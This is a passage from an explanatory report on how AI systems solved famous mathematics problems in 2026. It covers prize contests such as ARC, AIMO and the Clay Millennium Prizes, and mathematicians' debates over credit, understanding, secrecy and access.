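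The gap between contest entries and commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 narrowed a great deal, partly because the commercial models were nearing the maximum score. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because ARC Prize tests contest entries on puzzles that have never been sent to an outside company, and commercial models on a separate set that has been sent to the companies' servers.

Budgets also differ widely. The harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro to 54% in 2025 cost $31 a puzzle, about 150 times as much as the winning entry. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

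Some of the entrants' progress came from free models released by companies. According to ARC Prize (2026), the three leading entries for ARC-AGI-3 in the first half of 2026 all ran free models from Google or Alibaba. Tufa Labs, the leader then and the eventual winner of that track, attributed its gains to better models and their ability to read images, and found that hand-built tools made its results worse. On ARC-AGI-2, a free model of about the same size as those, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% in August, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. This was well above the previous year's winning score, though the test may have cost more than the contest allows. Chen's score was more than double Qwen's, so the entrants clearly added a lot.

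High scores would have come without the prize, since Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 by June, outside the contest. The strongest argument for the prize is that it paid for cheap, published methods, which the companies had little reason to produce, and that later entrants used these methods.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, even though their main models couldn't win the prize money. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) argues that laboratories will optimise for any well-defined target when there are incentives such as prize money. For these four companies, the target and the publicity seem to have been enough without it. Their attention also made the test less informative. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the models' success still depended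 on how well their training had covered this kind of task, which they regard as a new form of contamination.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets set up a $10 million fund in 2023 for AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half the money was for the first publicly shared system to do so, and smaller progress prizes went to the best results on sets of 50 new problems with whole-number answers. As with ARC, entrants had to publish their work and run it within fixed limits.

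In July 2024, a team called Numina won the first progress prize, worth $131,072, for solving 29 of the 50 problems. The contest attracted 1,161 teams and was the first competition of this kind for 32 of the top 100 people, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Numina trained a small free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to mix written reasoning with Python programs, run the programs and choose the most common answer. It released the model along with about 860,000 problems and solutions, which other groups used to train their own models.

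NVIDIA won the second round in 2025 by answering 34 of 50 problems correctly. OpenAI's o3-preview solved more than 40 of the same problems, but used far more computing power. NVIDIA also published another 540,000 problems. These training sets are probably the prize's most useful product so far, and a company competing for customers might well have kept them private.

For the third round, the organisers added a prize of $1,589,248 for solving 47 problems and allowed much larger models, up to roughly the size of OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120b. The leaders had solved 38 by the start of December, according to Deleted User 968128 (2025) in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a post on the Lean community's forum. Wizwand's *AIMO*, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists 46 for the 2026 winner. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the winner was one problem short of that prize.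 The scores of 29, 34 and 46 aren't directly comparable, because the problems became harder and the computing limits looser with each round.

The prize deserves little credit for AI reaching gold-medal standard. Google DeepMind's private system reached it in 2025, and that November DeepSeek, which had not entered the contest, released a free model with gold-level results on the same olympiad problems. At most, the prize made it easier for small teams to keep up.

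### Why a checked proof doesn't yet earn a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prizes have no progress payments, deadline or entry form. The institute awarded Perelman a prize in 2010, more than seven years after he posted the first part of his proof online. He had begun working towards the proof in the 1990s, before the prizes existed.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for an award:

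1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or an equivalent outlet, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution. The institute judges this from signs such as the articles, conferences and awards devoted to it.
4. The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

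If the institute decides that a solution deserves detailed consideration, it then appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. A Lean proof of the right statement satisfies the fourth condition and helps with the third, but not with the first two. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day Levent Alpöge released it, the institute could not have paid before 20 November 2028. The institute may relax its conditions for journals if its chosen experts think a published solution is likely to be correct. The rules make no such exception for the waiting period, although the institute can change them.

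The Clay Mathematics Institute kept to this position in its public statements in 2026. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, the institute acknowledged that the Riemann proof was formally verified, but said the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It added that the rules date from a time when formal checking was far less developed, but that the principles behind them, correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold.

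The institute has a good argument for delaying payment. Most mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, and many papers assume it, so learning that it is true would change less than learning why. The institute's three stated aims, which include showing the public that mathematics is unfinished, don't require it to pay quickly.

A delay also helps the institute assign credit. Under its rules, the institute gives special attention to whether a solution depends on earlier published insights, and it may give part of the prize to the people who published them. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy OpenAI's agents completed, would be obvious candidates. If the institute had paid in September, it would have had to choose among them, OpenAI and the rival researchers during a public argument.

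The two-year wait gives readers time to find mistakes, as a referee found the gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This reason for waiting is much weaker, however, for proofs in Lean. Lean's maintainers certified the Riemann proof in a day. If a journal now spends a year looking for a logical error in it, the main benefit will be what the referees learn about the mathematics.

The rules are also a strange way to obtain human understanding, because they reward the wrong people. The solver gets the money only after other mathematicians have understood the proof. Those mathematicians get nothing, since the rules allow a share for earlier insights but not for later explanations. Michael Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is the kind of work the institute hopes for, but it would not qualify for a share.

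Anyone thinking of spending their own money on a problem has another reason for caution, because the institute makes every decision at its sole discretion, gives unsuccessful authors no explanation and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. The rules also don't mention AI, so a company can't tell from them whether it could collect the prize. These rules matter little if the prize is meant as recognition, like a Fields Medal, but they are a serious weakness in an inducement prize. A sponsor who wanted both speed and understanding could pay half the money when independent checkers accept a formal proof, and the other half to whoever writes the explanation that specialists find most useful.

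### Did the money matter in 2026?

The $1 million prize can't have been OpenAI's reason for working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Estimates of the proof's computing cost range from $2.7 million to at least $10 million, so the company would have lost at least $1.7 million even if success had been certain. It also said that it would not claim the money.

The list of problems clearly did influence OpenAI. When its researchers heard the rumour about two Millennium problems, they set their agents to work on all six that were still open. Those six range from fluid flow to the theory of computation, and nobody would choose them together for mathematical reasons. They are grouped because a committee put them on the same list in 2000.

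The wording of the official problem description probably mattered too. Under that description, proving that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force counts as a solution, and OpenAI's agents proved this. Whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force is arguably the more natural question, and it is still open. Without a description that counted both results as solutions, OpenAI might have pursued a different result, or its proof might have looked like partial progress. Writing a precise problem description costs far less than $1 million, and it may determine which theorem people prove.

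For the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay list can have added little, because the problem had already been on Hilbert's list for a century.

A rough comparison also suggests that prize money made little difference. AI helped to solve two of the six open Millennium problems in 2026, or 33%. It helped to solve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to December, most of which carried no large prize. The Jacobian conjecture and the local smoothing conjecture had no million-dollar prize, and both were resolved within months of the Navier–Stokes problem. With only six Millennium problems, the comparison could easily miss a real effect. Those problems may also be harder than the others, so similar rates could hide some benefit from the money.

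The list probably owes some of its effect to the money, however. Quanta Magazine and other outlets put the million dollars in their headlines about the Navier–Stokes proof. People who have never studied a differential equation can tell from the sum that the question is important, and a company that wants publicity gains from that even if it never collects the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute remarked in an early report that a good problem focuses attention on something mathematicians would like to know, and the prize money probably helped to focus everyone else's attention. If so, the institute has had 26 years of advertising without paying any solver.

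Prize money may matter more as solutions become cheaper. Binder estimated, very uncertainly, that a typical successful solution cost $110 in computing. If the cost were anywhere near that, $1 million would be an enormous incentive for a student with a subscription to a public model, who has far less use for publicity than OpenAI does. It would also attract thousands of other people with the same model and the same idea, who would spend most of their money repeating one another's work.

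## What AI solutions do for the people who work on the problems

Other researchers can use a solution's theorem in their own work without reading the proof. They gain more if the proof teaches them a method that works elsewhere or helps them see why the theorem is true. The AI solutions of 2026 have produced theorems, but it's harder to tell how much anyone has learned from the proofs, since many are only weeks old.

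### Theorems that people can use without reading the proof

A theorem is most useful by itself when mathematicians already know what follows from it. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that certain polynomials in many yes-or-no variables must depend noticeably on at least one of them. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that they cared about this because they had proved that, if the conjecture was true, then on most inputs a quantum computer could not answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. When AI proved the conjecture in November 2026, this consequence immediately became a theorem too.

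OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, that it has no zeros with real part above 7/8, was also useful to people who hadn't studied the proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) is about a number that equals zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already shown that this number was at most 0.2. The paper assumes OpenAI's theorem, without examining the proof or its Lean version, and lowers the bound to about 0.14. The theorem alone gives a bound of only 0.28, so most of the work was in combining it with other calculations. A few weeks later, in November, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that the constant is zero.

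### Follow-up papers on the zeta function

At least seven follow-ups to the 7/8 theorem had appeared by the end of November. The earliest, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), is dated 10 October, four days after OpenAI's release. Liu adjusted three parameters in the argument and lowered the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874957, with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

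Ignoring smaller factors, the 7/8 theorem allows the number of primes up to 10²⁴ to differ from its predicted value by about 10²¹. Liu's version reduces that by about 0.25%, while the Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 10¹². The more useful part of Liu's paper is probably its proof that adjusting the parameters further cannot improve the result. Getting a better result from this argument would require improving one of the estimates it relies on.

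Other follow-ups include Sang's *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which also works on the boundary, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which extends the result to functions attached to other number systems.

Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, aimed instead for a shorter and more readable proof. OpenAI's argument uses special properties of numbers built from √−3. Ji works with numbers of the form *a* + *bi* and shortens the proof by citing a published estimate instead of deriving it at length. The drawback is a much weaker boundary, 599/600, or about 0.998. OpenAI's result already implies Ji's, and the Riemann hypothesis would imply both. Still, Ji's paper is better evidence than the other follow-ups that someone has tried to make the result understandable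 and not just to improve the numbers.

Follow-up papers used to be a reasonable measure of how much people had learned from a result, but they are less reliable now that a model can extend another model's proof without any person learning from it. Liu used AI to search for better bounds, and Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in OpenAI's own release cite the 7/8 theorem. Journal citations can't yet show how much people have learned either, because two months is often too short for a journal to referee a paper.

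### How long it takes to understand a proof

In a post on a social network for mathematicians, Tao describes a change from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance. Mathematicians have to generate, verify and digest a proof, and generation has far outpaced the other two steps. Lean has since closed much of the gap between generation and verification, but it doesn't help anyone digest a proof.

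One good example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large family of optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than the standard methods do. OpenAI's October release contained a proof of it with a Lean certificate. Aaronson published the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

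Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known results seemed to rule that out. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one central component was for, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. The proof relies on a strange new recursive code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy), which she called "alien craziness". She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, but thought there was a lot to learn from this one. So the paper may well contain a new method, though she sent these messages on the evening of the release.

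Only a few dates indicate how long such work takes. Ji's paper came out between four and eight weeks after OpenAI's. Michael Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof was long but still incomplete after two days. Henry Wilton, who works on some of the group theory problems that OpenAI solved, expected the proofs he cares about to take months. These cases can't give an average, and the proofs that are easiest to explain will be explained first. A better measure would be the time until someone who had no part in the work can teach a course on it.

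OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism. When it announced its proof of the local smoothing conjecture and two other discoveries on 26 October, it described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results, and followed their advice on how to release each result. This arrangement, which OpenAI calls an experiment, gives specialists some control over the release but leaves other people to explain the company's results.

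### Tao's argument about scarce problems and secrecy

Just after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, Tao warned that people were mining the supply of good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Binder's count of the 100 most-discussed problems gives an idea of how fast the supply could shrink. If AI solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, 21 of the 100 would be left after two years, compared with 98 at the old rate of about 1% a year.

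The shortage Tao describes is of problems that people have already found to be fruitful, which take much longer to replace than other hard questions. Solutions do raise new questions, as the Navier–Stokes proof did by leaving open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. But anyone can write down a hard question, and most aren't worth years of work. Mathematicians often learn that a problem is a good one by failing to solve it and discovering connections to other subjects along the way, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. If a model solves a new question within hours, they may never find out what else they could have learned from it.

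Tao also worries about secrecy. He argues that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now attract a huge AI effort, which solves the problem before the original project has reached its potential. This is close to what happened with Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI started its run after hearing a rumour. Researchers might stop sharing promising ideas as a result, which would reverse a centuries-old tradition of open science.

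Companies can also converge on a problem without any known rumour. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same famous conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of larger grids by addition and multiplication, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparably quick way exists for the permanent. Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger bound than OpenAI. A mathematician who had been close to a proof would have been beaten by both companies on the same day.

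AI solutions could make mathematicians less willing to share ideas. Suppose a mathematician has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. If she publishes her main idea, the chance that somebody solves it rises to 60%, but in five out of six of those cases a company with more computing power solves it first. Publishing is much better for mathematics, but it reduces her own chance from 30% to 10%. If she received half the credit whenever someone else completed her idea, her expected share of the credit after publishing would be 10% plus half of 50%, or 35%. That is more than the 30% she could expect from working alone, so she would have a reason to publish.

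Tao's warning about secrecy is a prediction that could be tested by comparing how many talks and preprints describe unfinished work before and after September 2026. Mathematicians have also worked in secret before, as Wiles did.

Tao has also proposed marking some open problems as requiring an explanation as well as an answer. A Lean proof would establish the theorem, but the problem would stay on the list until someone had explained why the theorem is true. This is similar to the Clay Mathematics Institute's position on the Riemann proof, but it could apply to thousands of problems that carry no prize. The label can't stop a company from publishing a proof without an explanation, but it could influence a company that wants publicity for closing a famous problem, if mathematicians and journalists respect the label. Somebody would also have to judge the explanations, which is slower and more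 subjective than running Lean.

### Credit for theorems and credit for ideas

David Bessis, a former research mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that AI has exposed a fault in how mathematicians reward each other. He says his most innovative work was a pair of definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. His reputation came instead from using one of those definitions to prove a classical conjecture.

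Rewarding theorems worked well enough when people had to invent new concepts to prove hard ones. A solved conjecture was a sign of a new concept, and it was much easier to judge than the concept itself. AI may break this connection by proving theorems without producing concepts people can use. If the rewards stay the same, the model's owner gets the credit, and nobody has much reason to make the proof understandable.

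Bessis once announced a theorem at the bottom of a slide, hoping that a younger mathematician would work out the details. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to write it up.

He sees the same thing in the startup Math Inc's formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, for which she won a Fields Medal. A group of Lean users had been working on a formal version for years. Math Inc built on their work, stopped communicating, and then announced a complete proof of about 200,000 lines. Lean had checked the proof, but it wasn't organised so that other people could reuse its parts. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing work of turning a one-off proof into general definitions and results that fit the rest of the library "canonization". That work is slow, and Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first.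 Patrick Massot, another Lean expert, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that companies are less likely to destroy.

Earlier in 2026, Bessis also imagined a company releasing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The proof that Alpöge released in November had 17.4 million lines.

Later events only partly support Bessis. Within a week, Anthropic's staff had shortened the proof and prepared a more readable edition, and Rubinstein had started his guide. Ji's paper is also an attempt to explain a theorem credited to someone else. People will evidently do some of this work without the main reward, at least for the most famous results, but it may take much longer for anyone to explain the proof of a conjecture ranked 300th.

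Bessis thinks mathematics contains an enormous number of unnoticed connections, which he calls the Overhang, and that AI models are well placed to find them because no person can read more than a tiny part of the literature. Roman Sauer found his own trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, which fits this view well. He saw this as a reason for optimism, and told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what a mathematician does rather than retreat to whatever still seems uniquely human.

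### The argument over OpenAI's October release

Mathematicians had been organising before October. In June, a group proposed rules for AI in their subject (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). In September, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

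The harshest response to the 372 results came from the Association for Human Mathematics, which wants human understanding to be at the centre of mathematics. In a statement that Tao reposted on his blog, the association rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject, called the release a demonstration of power, and objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026).

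Aaronson reports that people on social media widely mocked that sentence. He compares it to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those strange identities. He thinks open problems are there for anyone to solve, even a hated corporation. He sees no argument that reserving them for people would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce once anyone with a subscription has the same abilities.

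This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody asked, but a weaker one to AHM's concerns about understanding and about the power of a few companies. Aaronson partly shares those concerns, and he wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. He also admits that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a theoretically faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, but by his rough figures the smaller exponent saves less than one part in a trillion on any realistic input. He welcomes the results because mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them could do new things, some of them practical. That benefit depends on people (or other models) extracting the ideas from the proofs, so he and AHM disagree less about the value of understanding than their tone suggests.

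AHM made a similar case against the Riemann proof, complaining that AI companies put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It also claimed that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but Lean's maintainers certified the proof the next day, which weakened that claim. Its claim that no human could reasonably say they understood the proof was much stronger.

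Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, collected more than a hundred short reactions to the October release. Tim Santens had thought a result like the 7/8 theorem was science fiction. Xiaolei Wu saw that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, including one he had often tried to solve with ChatGPT. Nicholas Williams said that the goal must always be human understanding, but that he was sad to see the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart.

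Wilton was angrier. He argues that open problems are a resource, built up by mathematicians over decades or centuries, that gives the community long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He objects that OpenAI doesn't name authors on its papers or submit them to journals, and that its models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made available for free. The reactions record how people who chose to write in felt in the first days. They show that respected mathematicians hold very different views, but not how common each view is.

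### Access to models and computing

OpenAI's response to the medallists' declaration led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the group is independent. Its members are unpaid, no company takes part in their conversations, and they have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. But the group can only advise, and OpenAI declined its request about testing on internal models.

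OpenAI has offered researchers free access to its public models instead. In July, its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced places for 100,000 people. By August, OpenAI had received over 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 researchers, and it drew lots for the first 10,000 places. In November, *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants and a new total of 200,000 places. Each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus.

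By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what people share through the programme. This partly addresses the fear of researchers such as Andreas Thom that their unpublished ideas could end up in a model. Free access also helps mathematicians without grants, but it doesn't include the company's internal models or computing on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run. Researchers outside the companies will still have to choose problems that need less computing or rely on a company's goodwill.

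OpenAI has also published a survey of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT. *Science at the Frontier* reports that 98% of them expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who already use a product are likely to think well of it, and the figure measures their expectations rather than how much faster their research has become.

### Students

Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, worries most that bright young people may no longer have enough reason to put in the years of effort it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, who wonders how long research mathematics will last as a profession outside the most elite institutions. Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has argued that there has never been a better time to become a mathematician.

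These are opinions, and two months would be too short to see an effect on careers. Universities could start collecting better evidence now by recording how many doctoral students have to change topic because AI has solved their problem, how long students take to write a first paper, and how many leave.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a dispute about students that ended in a practical compromise. In August some undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and received the full amount, which OpenAI promised to match. Then Tasmin Chu, a graduate student, drafted an open letter warning that companies would take the credit for the students' work and that the event would produce a lot of worthless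 mathematics. About 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter, and about as many people applied to take part in the event or judge it.

Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at the institute, got the two sides to talk. Both companies withdrew from the event, Anthropic by mutual agreement, and XTX Markets and a nonprofit led by Tao took over the support. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested changing the goal to finding new proofs of old results, and the organisers agreed. They looked for theorems whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand, including one whose proof fills a whole 1963 issue of a journal. Teams still have 40 hours with AI, but some then spend two months with mentors revising and writing up what they found.
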